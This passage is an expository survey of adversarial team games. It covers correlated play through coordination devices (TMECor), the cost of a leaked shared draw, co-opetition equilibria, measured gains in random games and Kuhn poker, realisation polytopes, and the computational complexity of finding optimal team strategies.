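Brice and colleagues prove that this is the best possible. They start with sources that can produce any number between 0 and 1, and show that the team loses nothing by replacing each one with a biased coin. That leaves finitely many ways to respond to the coins, and they checked these by computer. They also prove more generally that if the opponent has *k* actions, each shared source needs only *k* different results.

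In larger teams where every pair shares a source, most of the sources turn out to be useless.

| Teammates | Private coins | A source for each pair | One coin for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.139 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Four teammates do best by splitting into two pairs. Each pair tosses its own fair coin, and the team ignores the other four sources. Five teammates split into a pair and a trio, and the trio uses the biased coins. Brice and colleagues conjecture that the same pattern is optimal for teams of every size, and have verified this for teams of up to seven.

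In general, deciding whether a team with partly shared sources can guarantee a given payoff may take exponential time or worse. Limiting how many sources each member sees helps, but the problem is still at least as hard as any in ∃ℝ, even for two teammates who have only private coins and choose once. Brice and colleagues prove this by giving the opponent actions that punish the teammates unless both use the same probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ. The team's payoffs against the opponent's other actions are then sums of products *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, and they can be chosen to encode any system of quadratic inequalities of this kind.

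Finding some Nash equilibrium of a one-shot team game is probably easier than finding the best one. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals report in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that finding some equilibrium is complete for the class CLS. Problems in CLS always have a solution, and methods similar to gradient descent can find one, though perhaps very slowly. But in the matching game, an equilibrium found this way could be the one where the team scores nothing.

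Partial sharing of randomness is still largely unexplored in games with many rounds. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* lists several open cases, including subteams with their own random source, teams with only a few shared random bits, and teams that can use a coordination device only before play.

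## Drawing joint plans before play: definition and measured gain

A team whose members can meet before the game and share a secret can draw a complete joint plan at random instead of randomising separately. The partners in the matching game did this with their shared coin, which doubled their guarantee. In three-card Kuhn poker, a shared coin brings no gain. Researchers have since worked out how large the gain can get, and measured it in randomly generated games and in poker.

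### From Aumann's mediator to the TMECor

Robert Aumann introduced correlated play in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (1974). A mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take. If no player can gain by disobeying, the result is a correlated equilibrium. The mediator has only one chance to speak in a one-shot game, but could also speak during play in a game with several moves. Françoise Forges (1986) studied mediators who receive reports from the players during the game.

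Celli and Gatti adapted both ideas to a team with an opponent. Their communication device is a mediator like Forges's, whom team members consult during play. Their correlation device is closer to Aumann's, but it recommends complete plans and does so only before play. Farina and colleagues renamed it a coordination device because "correlation" suggests that players need a reason to follow the recommendations.

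The formal definition is short. Let *x*(*σ*) be the probability that the device draws joint plan *σ*, and let *u*(*σ*, *y*) be the team's expected payoff when it follows *σ* and the opponent plays *y*. The team's expected payoff is then

*u*(*x*, *y*) = sum over all *σ* of *x*(*σ*) × *u*(*σ*, *y*).

A team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device (TMECor) consists of a distribution *x* over the team's joint plans and an opponent strategy *y* such that neither side can improve its payoff by changing only its own choice. Carminati and colleagues define it equivalently as a Nash equilibrium in normal-form strategies between the coordinator and the opponent.

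A game can have several such equilibria, but they all give the team the same payoff, as *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (2021) notes. When teammates randomise separately, different equilibria can give the team different payoffs, as the matching game showed.

### Using the device

The members agree on a list of joint plans with probabilities, draw one in secret and follow it whatever happens. An opponent who knows the list can rule out plans by watching the team's moves. This cannot reduce the team's guarantee, which holds against every opponent strategy, including those that react to what the team does.

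Celli and Gatti prove that at least one TMECor uses no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences in the sequence form. The best distribution solves a linear program with one constraint for each of these sequences and one more requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. Such a program always has a solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints, and one of those variables is the payoff. In three-card Kuhn poker the opponent has 25 sequences, so the partners never need more than 25 of their 16,777,216 joint plans. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2020) reports that a few well-chosen plans are often enough, if one partner may still randomise within each plan.

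### What a leak costs

In the matching game, a shared coin that the opponent can see earns the team nothing, while private coins guarantee 1/2. Suppose instead that the opponent learns the draw only with probability *λ*, and the partners can't tell whether it has leaked. The team averages 1 when the draw stays secret and 0 when it leaks, so the shared coin guarantees 1 − *λ*, which is better than private coins if *λ* < 1/2.

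The partners might try to hedge by following the coin most of the time. Let each of them follow it with probability *r*, at least 1/2, and do the opposite otherwise, deciding separately. Their guarantee is then

(1 − *λ*) × [*r*² + (1 − *r*)²] + *λ* × 2(1 − *r*)².

With *λ* = 0.3, always following the coin guarantees 0.7, but following it 90% of the time guarantees only 0.58. The expression is a sum of upward-curving terms in *r*, so it is largest at one end of the range, where the partners either follow the coin exactly (*r* = 1) or ignore it (*r* = 1/2).

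The opponent can also learn the draw from the results of play. Suppose the partners play the matching game twice and keep the same draw. In the first round they average 1. If the opponent picked left, a loss of 2 means the partners played AC, and no loss means they played BD. Knowing the draw, the opponent can hold the team to nothing in the second round, so the team's average over the two rounds is 1/2, the same as with private coins. To avoid this, the partners need a new toss for each round. If they can't meet between rounds, they can make both tosses beforehand, because a joint plan for the two-round game specifies actions for both rounds.

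### Why teammates obey

Teammates need no incentive to follow the draw, because they share one payoff. Suppose that, in a TMECor, one member receives plan *p* and could do better on average by following *p*′. The team could then replace *p* with *p*′ in every joint plan that contains *p*, which would raise its expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. But the team's distribution is already a best reply to that strategy, so no such *p*′ exists. The same argument rules out gains from several members deviating together, whereas a correlated equilibrium only has to rule out gains from a player deviating alone.

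Teammates can safely learn their whole plan at the start because they share one payoff. A self-interested player who learns the whole plan then may be able to exploit it, so a mediator might do better to reveal each instruction only when the player needs it. Celli and Gatti mention three kinds of correlated equilibrium for games with several moves, which let the players carry out the same strategies but give them different opportunities to profit from disobeying.

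### Partners who want different things

The argument fails if the members' payoffs differ. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which each of two partners either dares or chickens out. The opponent also has two actions, but one is always worse than the other, so we can treat the opponent's choice as fixed. The partners' payoffs, with partner 1's first, are as follows.

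| | Partner 2 chickens out | Partner 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 chickens out | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Partner 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If we treat the partners as a team and add up their payoffs, the best joint plan is for both to chicken out, which gives a total of 12. But each partner would then rather dare and get 7 instead of 6. If both dare, they get nothing.

A mediator can still help. Suppose the mediator tells both partners to chicken out with probability 1/2, and otherwise tells one partner, chosen with equal probability, to dare and the other to chicken out. A partner who hears "dare" knows that the other will chicken out, so obeys and earns 7. A partner who hears "chicken out" knows there is a 2/3 probability that the other heard the same. Obeying then earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and daring earns 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, so disobeying gains nothing. The partners' combined payoff averages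 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 9 = 10.5.

The partners can't do better without giving one of them a reason to disobey. Let *c* be the probability that both chicken out and *d* the probability that only partner 2 dares. Partner 1 obeys an instruction to chicken out only if 6*c* + 2*d* is at least 7*c*, so *c* can't exceed 2*d*. In the same way, *c* can't exceed twice the probability that only partner 1 dares. Adding the two conditions, *c* is at most the probability that exactly one partner dares, and therefore at most 1/2. Since their total payoff is 12 when both chicken out and 9 when exactly one dares, it can't average more than 10.5.

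| How the partners choose | Combined payoff | Would both obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Both always chicken out | 12 | No |
| The mediator's draw | 10.5 | Yes |
| Each dares separately with probability 1/3 | 9.33 | Yes |

The mediator must also keep each partner's instruction hidden from the other. If both partners saw the whole draw, either would dare after learning that the other had been told to chicken out. Each possible result of the draw would then have to be a Nash equilibrium of chicken, and the best of these gives a total of 9.33. Partners with different payoffs therefore need someone they trust to make the draw for them, whereas teammates who share one payoff can all observe it.

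Zhang calls the general solution a co-opetition equilibrium. In it, the opponent plays a best reply to the team's distribution, and no team member can gain by disobeying, given the opponent's strategy. Such an equilibrium always exists because every Nash equilibrium is an example. But finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium between two players with unrelated payoffs, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. In a one-shot game with a shared payoff, a linear program that lists all the joint actions finds the team's best distribution.

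Zhang also shows that a team can lose an unlimited amount by ignoring its members' differences. The proof uses larger versions of chicken, in which a lone darer gets *m*, the other partner gets *m* − 5, and each gets *m* − 1 if both chicken out. The loss is unlimited because the proof assumes that both partners disobey at the same time by daring, and so score nothing. If only one disobeys, the team still gets 2*m* − 5, which is at most 3 less than the best total available, however large *m* is.

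Zhang proves that a team can act as one player if each member's gain from disobeying is always a fixed positive multiple of the team's gain, so the members' payoffs need not be identical. Poker players who pool their winnings and split them 70 to 30 satisfy this condition. The partners in chicken could also satisfy it by agreeing to divide their total equally. Each would then get 6 when both chicken out and only 4.5 after switching to dare, so both would obey and the team would get the full 12. Zhang proves these results for one-shot games and leaves games with several moves to later work.

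### How large the gain can be

Basilico and colleagues measure how much a team with one shared payoff gains from drawing plans jointly. Their measure, the price of uncorrelation, is the payoff the team can guarantee by drawing jointly divided by the payoff it can guarantee by randomising separately. This ratio makes sense only if payoffs can't be negative, so they first rescale every game's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. In the secret-bit game, where the team gets 1 or −1, a shared coin raises the guarantee from −1/2 to 0. After rescaling, these guarantees become 1/4 and 1/2, so the ratio is 2.

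*Team–maxmin equilibrium* proves that, in a one-shot game with *n* players, including the opponent, and *m* actions each, the ratio is never more than *m*ⁿ⁻². The proof turns any joint distribution into separate ones that keep at least a fixed fraction of its value. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the team's best joint distribution gives to the combination of actions *a*, and let *v* be its guarantee. The members now randomise separately:

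- Member 1 picks each action with the total probability it had under *p*.
- Each of the other *n* − 2 members picks uniformly among the actions they used under *p*.

Member 1 plays their action in *a* with probability at least *p*(*a*), because *a* is one of the combinations that contain this action. Each other member plays theirs with probability at least 1/*m*. The team therefore plays *a* with probability at least *p*(*a*)/*m*ⁿ⁻². Since no payoff is negative, the team gets at least 1/*m*ⁿ⁻² of what the joint distribution would give it against any opponent strategy, so its guarantee is at least *v*/*m*ⁿ⁻².

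Some games reach this limit. Suppose the team wins 1 if all *n* players, including the opponent, choose the same action. With a joint draw, the teammates always agree and match the opponent with probability 1/*m*. If they choose separately, their best guarantee is (1/*m*)ⁿ⁻¹, by the same argument as for the guessers in the spy game. The ratio is *m*ⁿ⁻². The matching game is the smallest case, with *m* = 2 and *n* = 3, so doubling the team's guarantee with a coin is the largest gain possible in a game of that size.

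In a game with several moves, a player may have different numbers of actions at different points, so Celli and Gatti express the ratio in terms of *L*, the number of outcomes in the tree. If all *n* players choose among *m* actions, the tree has *L* = *m*ⁿ outcomes, and the ratio becomes

*m*ⁿ⁻² = *m*ⁿ/*m*² = *L*/*m*².

For a given *L* this is largest when *m* is as small as possible. With two actions each, it is *L*/4.

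Celli and Gatti use the spy game to show what communication during play can add. The spy has only one move, so the tree has *L* = *m*ⁿ⁻¹ outcomes. The last two rows of the table are ratios of the values found earlier (1 with communication, 1/*m* with joint plans and *m*²⁻ⁿ with neither).

| Comparison | Ratio | Number of outcomes | Largest ratio in terms of *L* | Ratio with 64 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
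| Joint plans over separate randomisation | *m*ⁿ⁻² | *m*ⁿ | *L*/4, with *m* = 2 | 16 |
| Communication over separate randomisation | *m*ⁿ⁻² | *m*ⁿ⁻¹ | *L*/2, with *m* = 2 | 32 |
| Communication over joint plans | *m* | *m*ⁿ⁻¹ | √*L*, with *n* = 3 | 8 |

These examples show that the worst case is at least this bad. Celli and Gatti don't prove that no other tree is worse.

A large ratio doesn't always mean a large gain. In the 64-outcome version of the example for joint plans, five teammates have two actions each, and a joint draw raises their chance of winning from 1/32 to 1/2, a gain of about 0.47. With more teammates, the ratio grows without limit, but the gain never reaches 0.5, because the team can't match the opponent more than half the time.

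### Gains in random games

A team whose members randomise separately may lose much less in typical games than in the worst case. Basilico and colleagues generated one-shot games with three, four or five players and random payoffs between 0 and 1, using 100 games for each combination of player count and number of actions. They computed the joint value exactly and divided it by the best separate guarantee their solver could find, so the true ratios may be smaller but not larger. With three players, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew towards 150, whereas the worst-case ratio for 150 actions is 150.

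Random payoffs make a high ratio almost impossible, however. In a three-player game with 40 actions each, if the two teammates choose uniformly and separately, their expected payoff against any one opponent action is the average of 1,600 random numbers between 0 and 1. This is very close to 1/2, even for the opponent's best action. No team can get more than 1, even with a joint draw, so the ratio can't be much above 2. In the worst-case games, by contrast, nearly every combination of actions gives a payoff of 0, and a team that fails to coordinate gets almost nothing.

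Basilico and colleagues also tested several families of more structured games. Most gave similar results, but in a model of firms competing on price, joint draws seemed to matter more as the number of actions rose.

Celli and Gatti ran a similar experiment on random trees. Every decision had two actions, and payoffs were again uniform between 0 and 1. They generated 20 games for each combination of settings. One setting was the probability that a new position would join an existing information set instead of starting its own. When this probability is zero, every player sees everything, and neither communication nor joint plans can help the team.

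In three-player games with 2¹¹ = 2,048 outcomes, communication during play earned the team less than twice as much, on average, as joint plans did. The ratio can exceed 45 in a tree of that size, as in the spy game, since √2,048 is about 45.3. The average ratio rose as the players saw less, but hardly changed as the trees grew. These results are evidence that a team with joint plans seldom loses much by being unable to communicate during play, but they don't measure how much the team gains from joint plans. The limit on ratios in games with random payoffs also applies here, but more loosely, because an opponent who moves late in the tree can steer play away from the team's better outcomes.

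### Gains in three-player poker

Farina and colleagues compared the two kinds of team in three-player Kuhn poker, which has the structure that random games lack. The opponent acted second, and the deck had three to seven cards. They ran a general-purpose solver for up to 15 hours per game for the team whose members randomise separately. For the team that draws joint plans, they used their own algorithm, which improves both sides' strategies step by step.

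| Cards in the deck | Separate randomisation (TME) | Joint plans (TMECor) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0335 | 0.0098 |
| 5 | 0.0116 | 0.0205 | 0.0089 |
| 6 | 0.0207 | 0.0329 | 0.0122 |
| 7 | 0.0198 | 0.0333 | 0.0135 |

The figures are in chips per hand. With four cards, the partners would gain about one chip in every hundred hands by drawing joint plans. This raises their winnings by 41%, a large percentage only because they win so little without joint plans. The team can lose up to four chips in a hand and win up to two. If we rescale these payoffs to run from 0 to 1, as Basilico and colleagues do, the ratio is between 1.002 and 1.003 for every deck with more than three cards.

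Even these small gains may be overestimates. The solver never proved that it had found the best separate strategies, so the true TME values may be higher than the table shows.

The TMECor figures are also doubtful, because Farina and colleagues give other values for the same games elsewhere in the paper. With four cards and the opponent acting second, the team gets 0.0259 when both sides use their average strategies from 1,000 steps of the algorithm, and 0.0215 when the opponent plays a best reply to the team's average strategy. In the comparison with TME, which used up to 5,000 steps, the team gets 0.0335 with TMECor. Since all TMECors of a game have the same value, at most one of these three numbers can be exact.

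We can check the reported results against the three-card game, because we know its exact value. The earlier argument shows that this value is zero wherever the opponent sits, so the reported 0.0004 is too high to be a payoff that the team is guaranteed. Joint plans therefore gain the team nothing in this game, which contradicts Farina and colleagues' conclusion that they always make the team better off.

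The fairest comparison is between two guarantees. The TME figures are guarantees because they are calculated against an opponent who plays a best reply to the solver's strategies.

| Cards in the deck | Guarantee found with separate randomisation | Guarantee found with joint plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0215 | −0.0022 |
| 5 | 0.0116 | 0.0137 | 0.0021 |
| 6 | 0.0207 | 0.0262 | 0.0055 |
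| 7 | 0.0198 | 0.0271 | 0.0073 |

The negative difference for four cards can't be real, because a team with a coordination device can also play any separate strategies. Its true guarantee is therefore at least 0.0237, which the algorithm hadn't reached. With seven cards, joint plans still do better, but by only about half of the reported gain.

An exact calculation would settle the matter for joint plans, and it is feasible. Celli and Gatti's exact algorithm solved the four-card game in nine seconds and the seven-card game in under three hours, but Farina and colleagues report only its running times, not the values it found.

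In the four-card game, the order of play affects the team's result more than joint plans do. The strategies that Farina and colleagues found guarantee the team 0.0369 chips per hand when the opponent acts first, 0.0215 when the opponent acts second and −0.0474 when the opponent acts last. Moving the opponent from second to last lowers the team's guarantee by about 0.07 chips per hand, seven times the largest gain from joint plans in the four-card comparison.

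## What each kind of strategy can realise, and the cost of finding the best

In four-card Kuhn poker, a coordinated strategy assigns probabilities to about 4.3 billion joint plans, but the game has only 312 outcomes, so many different distributions must produce the same results. Farina and colleagues therefore describe a team's strategy with one number per outcome, in what they call the realisation form.

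### One number per outcome

Let *x*(*σ*) be the probability that the team draws joint plan *σ*. For each outcome *z*, define

*ω*(*z*) = sum of *x*(*σ*) over all joint plans *σ* that allow *z*.

This is the team's own factor in the probability of *z*. If *c*(*z*) is the factor from chance and *y*(*z*) the factor from the opponent, the team's expected payoff is

sum over all *z* of *u*(*z*) × *c*(*z*) × *ω*(*z*) × *y*(*z*).

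Two distributions over joint plans with the same *ω* are therefore interchangeable. The numbers *ω*(*z*) need not add up to 1, because they leave out the probabilities of chance's and the opponent's moves. In the matching game with a shared coin, AC and BD each have the value 1/2 after the opponent picks left and 1/2 after the opponent picks right, so the total is 2.

A joint plan gives a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each outcome it allows. A coordinated strategy gives a weighted average of such lists. The team's possible realisations therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and every corner comes from a joint plan.

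### What two small games forbid

In the matching game, neither partner sees the opponent's move. Number the outcomes as follows.

| Opponent's move | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | *ω*₁ | *ω*₂ | *ω*₃ | *ω*₄ |
| Right | *ω*₅ | *ω*₆ | *ω*₇ | *ω*₈ |

The team can produce any non-negative numbers that satisfy

*ω*₅ + *ω*₆ + *ω*₇ + *ω*₈ = 1
*ω*₁ = *ω*₅, *ω*₂ = *ω*₆, *ω*₃ = *ω*₇, *ω*₄ = *ω*₈.

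Under these equations, the team can't play any pair of actions more often after left than after right. This is the only restriction, so the partners can correlate their choices with each other freely.

In the other example from Farina and colleagues, player 1 sees the opponent's move and chooses A or B after left, and C or D after right. Player 2 sees nothing and chooses E or F.

| Opponent's move | A or C, with E | A or C, with F | B or D, with E | B or D, with F |
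|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | *ω*₁ | *ω*₂ | *ω*₃ | *ω*₄ |
| Right | *ω*₅ | *ω*₆ | *ω*₇ | *ω*₈ |

The constraints are now

*ω*₅ + *ω*₆ + *ω*₇ + *ω*₈ = 1
*ω*₁ + *ω*₃ = *ω*₅ + *ω*₇
*ω*₂ + *ω*₄ = *ω*₆ + *ω*₈.

Player 1 may react to the opponent's move, but player 2 must choose E equally often after left and after right, and likewise F.

To check that the list is complete, take any non-negative numbers that satisfy it and let *e* = *ω*₁ + *ω*₃. The partners secretly draw E with probability *e* and F otherwise, and player 2 plays the letter they drew. If it is E, player 1 picks A after left with probability *ω*₁/*e* and C after right with probability *ω*₅/*e*. If it is F, these probabilities are *ω*₂/(1 − *e*) and *ω*₆/(1 − *e*). These choices reproduce all eight numbers.

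In this second game, if the partners randomise separately, their realisations must also satisfy the matching game's product condition, both after left (*ω*₁*ω*₄ = *ω*₂*ω*₃) and after right (*ω*₅*ω*₈ = *ω*₆*ω*₇). These realisations form a three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional polytope.

### Mixing behavioural strategies

The convex hull of a set consists of all mixtures of its points. Farina and colleagues prove that the coordinated set is the convex hull of the behavioural set, provided the coordinator isn't absent-minded.

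The hull contains every coordinated strategy, because a coordinated strategy is a mixture of joint plans and each joint plan is a combination of behavioural strategies in which every local probability is 0 or 1.

For the converse, the members can make all their local draws before the game, so every behavioural combination has the same realisation as some distribution over joint plans. A mixture of these distributions is also a distribution over joint plans, so the same is true of every mixture of behavioural combinations.

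The absent-minded driver shows why the proviso matters. A driver who tosses a coin at each junction sometimes takes the second turn-off. No mixture of the driver's two plans ever leads there, so this behavioural strategy lies outside the coordinated set. This can't happen to a team whose members all have perfect recall, because each of the coordinator's information sets belongs to one member, who never visits it twice in one play.

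The theorem means that a team can use a shared secret signal to select a behavioural strategy for each member, and leave the remaining randomness to private draws during play, instead of drawing complete plans. Both methods give the same realisations, but the signal may need far fewer values than the number of joint plans the team would otherwise have to mix. In the second game, a signal with two values, E and F, is enough to produce every realisation the team can achieve. If the team draws complete plans instead, most of these realisations need at least six joint plans, because mixtures of five points fill at most four dimensions and the polytope has five.

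### Constraints that are hard to list

A linear program needs constraints as well as variables. The sequence form gives a short list of constraints for a player with perfect recall, but Farina and colleagues warn that the list for a team may be exponentially long.

The earlier game in which two members each answer a random bit shows where the extra constraints come from. They win if their answers differ when both bits are 1 and match otherwise. The obvious constraints are that the four values for each pair of bits add up to 1, and that neither member's answer depends on the bit the other received. The following numbers satisfy both constraints.

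| Bits received | Answers 0, 0 | Answers 0, 1 | Answers 1, 0 | Answers 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each member answers 0 half the time, whatever bits chance deals. But a team with this realisation would always win, and no joint plan wins for more than three of the four pairs of bits. The values of the winning outcomes add up to 4 in the table, so the description of the polytope needs another constraint that this sum is at most 3.

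This small game has eight constraints of that kind. Suppose the answers must match for some of the four pairs of bits and differ for the others. No joint plan can satisfy this for all four pairs if the number that must differ is odd, and there are eight ways to choose one or three pairs out of four. When members have more private information, there can be many more such constraints.

*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* identifies a class of games in which the obvious constraints are enough. Two information sets meet if a single play can pass through both. If player 1 reaches two different information sets *I*₁ and *I*₂ by the same earlier actions, and player 2 reaches two different information sets *J*₁ and *J*₂ by the same earlier actions, the four sets form a triangle when *I*₁ meets both *J*₁ and *J*₂, and *I*₂ meets *J*₂. If the partners' interaction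 has no triangles, a linear program of polynomial size finds their best coordinated strategy.

Kuhn poker has triangles because one partner's Jack can occur with the other's Queen or King, and the first partner's Queen can also occur with the other's King. Of the paper's other standard test games, Liar's dice and Leduc poker also have triangles, while Goofspiel, in which players bid for prizes with cards from identical hands, has none.

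Private communication during play also makes the problem easy. Celli and Gatti split the members' information sets so that each member sees everything that any teammate has seen or done. The coordinator then has perfect recall, and the sequence form applies.

### A logic puzzle inside a team game

In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved that finding an equilibrium in normal-form strategies is NP-hard for two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges published a related hardness proof for correlated equilibria in 2008. Celli and Gatti observed that the games in this second proof are team games with two teammates, so finding a TMECor is hard for such teams. They also adapted Koller and Megiddo's proof to show that it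 is hard for teams with many members who have one information set each.

Carminati and colleagues give a short proof based on a 2001 argument by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "*p* is true, or *q* is false, or *r* is true", each with three variables, the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

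This becomes a game in which chance picks a clause and then one of its three variables. Player 1 sees only the variable and says "true" or "false". Player 2 sees only the clause and names one of its variables. The team wins if player 2 names the variable that chance picked and player 1's answer satisfies the clause.

A plan for player 1 gives a value to every variable, so it is a proposed solution to the puzzle. For each clause, player 2's best reply is to name a variable whose value satisfies the clause, if there is one. Chance has picked that variable with probability 1/3. If player 1's plan satisfies a fraction *s* of the clauses, the team therefore wins with probability *s*/3, and this probability can reach 1/3 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

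This game has no opponent, so shared randomness can't help, and the only difficulty is finding the best single joint plan. A team with an opponent faces the same problem when it looks for a best reply to a fixed opponent strategy, because it can treat the opponent's moves as chance moves.

Approximation is hard too. Celli and Gatti show that in trees up to 3*h* moves deep, no fast algorithm can guarantee the team more than (7/8)ʰ of its best possible payoff, unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm. At a depth of 30 moves, this bound is about 26%.

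A TME is harder to compute in practice. The team's payoff contains products of different members' probabilities, so the problem isn't a linear program even when all the constraints are known. Celli and Gatti report that no fast algorithm can find a TME's value to within a fixed error, even if every payoff is 0 or 1, again assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. In tests on random three-player games with a one-hour limit, they solved trees with more than 16,000 outcomes for teams that communicate during play and more than 2,000 for teams that draw joint plans. For members who randomise separately, running times grew quickly and varied widely from game to game.

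### No more plans than the opponent has sequences

The best joint plans are hard to find, but a team with one opponent never needs more of them than the opponent has sequences. Celli and Gatti derived this limit from linear programming. It can also be proved directly, and the direct proof gives a slightly lower limit in some games.

For each joint plan *σ* and each opponent sequence *q*, let *c*(*σ*, *q*) be the sum of payoff times chance probability over the outcomes that *σ* allows and that the opponent reaches with *q*. If the opponent plays *q* with weight *y*(*q*), then *σ* earns the team

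sum over all *q* of *c*(*σ*, *q*) × *y*(*q*).

Each joint plan thus has a list of numbers, one per sequence, and the guarantee of a coordinated strategy depends only on the weighted average of these lists.

Let *x* be a best coordinated strategy for the team, chosen to use as few joint plans as possible. Let *v* be its guarantee and *y* an equilibrium strategy for the opponent. No joint plan earns more than *v* against *y*, and the plans in *x* earn *v* on average, so each of them earns exactly *v*. We may assume that *v* isn't zero, because adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change anyone's best strategy.

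Now suppose *x* uses more joint plans than the opponent has sequences. Then there are more lists than entries in each list, so by linear algebra we can find numbers *d*(*σ*), not all zero, for which the sum of *d*(*σ*) × *c*(*σ*, *q*) over *σ* is zero for every *q*. If we multiply each of these sums by *y*(*q*) and add up over *q*, we get *v* times the sum of the *d*(*σ*), so this product is also zero. Since *v* isn't zero, the *d*(*σ*) add up to zero.

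Replacing each probability *x*(*σ*) by *x*(*σ*) + *t* × *d*(*σ*) keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1 and leaves the average list unchanged, so the guarantee is unchanged too. As *t* grows from zero, some probability eventually falls to zero. The resulting strategy is equally good but uses fewer joint plans, which contradicts the choice of *x*.

The proof only needs to count the opponent's sequences with which the game can end. In three-card Kuhn poker with the opponent acting first, this excludes the empty sequence and lowers the limit from 25 joint plans to 24. The limit can't be lower in general. In the spy game with ten actions, the opponent has ten such sequences, and the team needs ten joint plans because each plan wins against at most one action.

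The limit also makes a solution quick to check. A solution is a short list of joint plans with their probabilities, and a single opponent with perfect recall has a best reply that is easy to compute. The team's payoff against that reply is the payoff the list guarantees. Deciding whether a team can guarantee a given payoff with joint plans is therefore not only NP-hard but NP-complete. The same is true when members randomise separately, except that Carminati and colleagues allow a small error because the best probabilities may be irrational.

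### When the opponent is also a team

If the opponent is also a team, checking becomes hard, because finding the opposing team's best reply can require solving a 3-SAT instance. Carminati and colleagues worked out how much harder this makes the problem.

| How teammates randomise | Against one opponent | Against a team |
|---|---|---|
| By drawing joint plans | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Separately | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

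The class Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there an *X* that works whatever *Y* is?", where any given pair of *X* and *Y* can be tested quickly. Koller and Megiddo showed that finding the best guarantee is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if neither side may randomise. Carminati and colleagues extend this result to team members who randomise separately.

Their proof takes a logical formula with two groups of variables, *X* and *Y*, and builds a game between two teams of three. Chance gives each member of one team an *X* variable and each member of the other a *Y* variable, and each player chooses a value for the variable they receive. Teammates who give different values to the same variable incur a large penalty. If teammates randomise separately, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by giving fixed answers, so each team in effect commits to one complete assignment. The *X* team scores if the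 answers are enough to make the formula true. It can guarantee a positive payoff exactly when some assignment to *X* makes the formula true whatever the other team assigns to *Y*.

A team with a shared coin could switch between assignments at random without clashing, so this proof doesn't apply to it. Its problem belongs to Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to NP questions and use each answer to choose the next question. A standard example is finding the alphabetically last solution of a 3-SAT puzzle, with "true" after "false". The algorithm uses an NP question to check whether any solution makes the first variable true, fixes that variable accordingly, and moves on to the next.

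For two teams that draw joint plans, the algorithm proposes a realisation, then uses NP questions to check whether the team can produce it and whether the opposing team can hold the payoff below the target. Each failure rules out part of the space of possible realisations, and the algorithm needs only a polynomial number of failures to reach an answer. Carminati and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as any in Δ₂ᴾ by making two teams compete to name the alphabetically last solution of a puzzle.

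Every problem in Δ₂ᴾ is also in Σ₂ᴾ. Most researchers expect that some problems in Σ₂ᴾ are not in Δ₂ᴾ, though nobody has proved it. A shared coin raises what a team can guarantee and, if they are right, also makes the contest between two teams easier to solve.

A coordinator limited to behavioural strategies may have no equilibrium, as in the matching game. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that deciding whether an approximate one exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Deciding whether an exact one exists is ∃ℝ-hard, even for a zero-sum game in which one player has perfect recall and the other may pass through the same information set up to four times.

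### Column generation

Celli and Gatti find the best coordinated strategy without listing all the joint plans. Their method is column generation, so called because each joint plan is a column in the table of payoffs. It begins with an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, and a list containing only the team's best joint plan against that opponent. It then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game as if the team could use only the joint plans on the list. This gives a distribution for the team and a strategy for the opponent.
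2. Find the team's best reply to that opponent strategy among all joint plans.
3. If the reply does no better than the distribution from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list.

The matching game takes two rounds.

| Joint plans on the list | Team's guarantee | Opponent's strategy | Team's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | Always right | BD, worth 2 |
| AC, BD | 1 | Left or right, 1/2 each | AC or BD, worth 1 |

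The team's guarantee in each row is a lower bound on the value of the full game, since the team could keep to the plans on the list. The value of the best reply is an upper bound, because no joint plan earns more than that against the opponent's strategy. When the two bounds are equal, the team's strategy is optimal. The joint plans AD and BC never enter the list.

The guarantee doesn't always rise steadily. In the spy game with ten actions, it stays at zero until the list covers all ten, because the opponent can otherwise choose an action that no joint plan on the list matches. The method always ends, since there are finitely many joint plans, but it may need a great many rounds.

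Step 1 is a small linear program. Step 2 is NP-hard, and Celli and Gatti solve it as an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each outcome.

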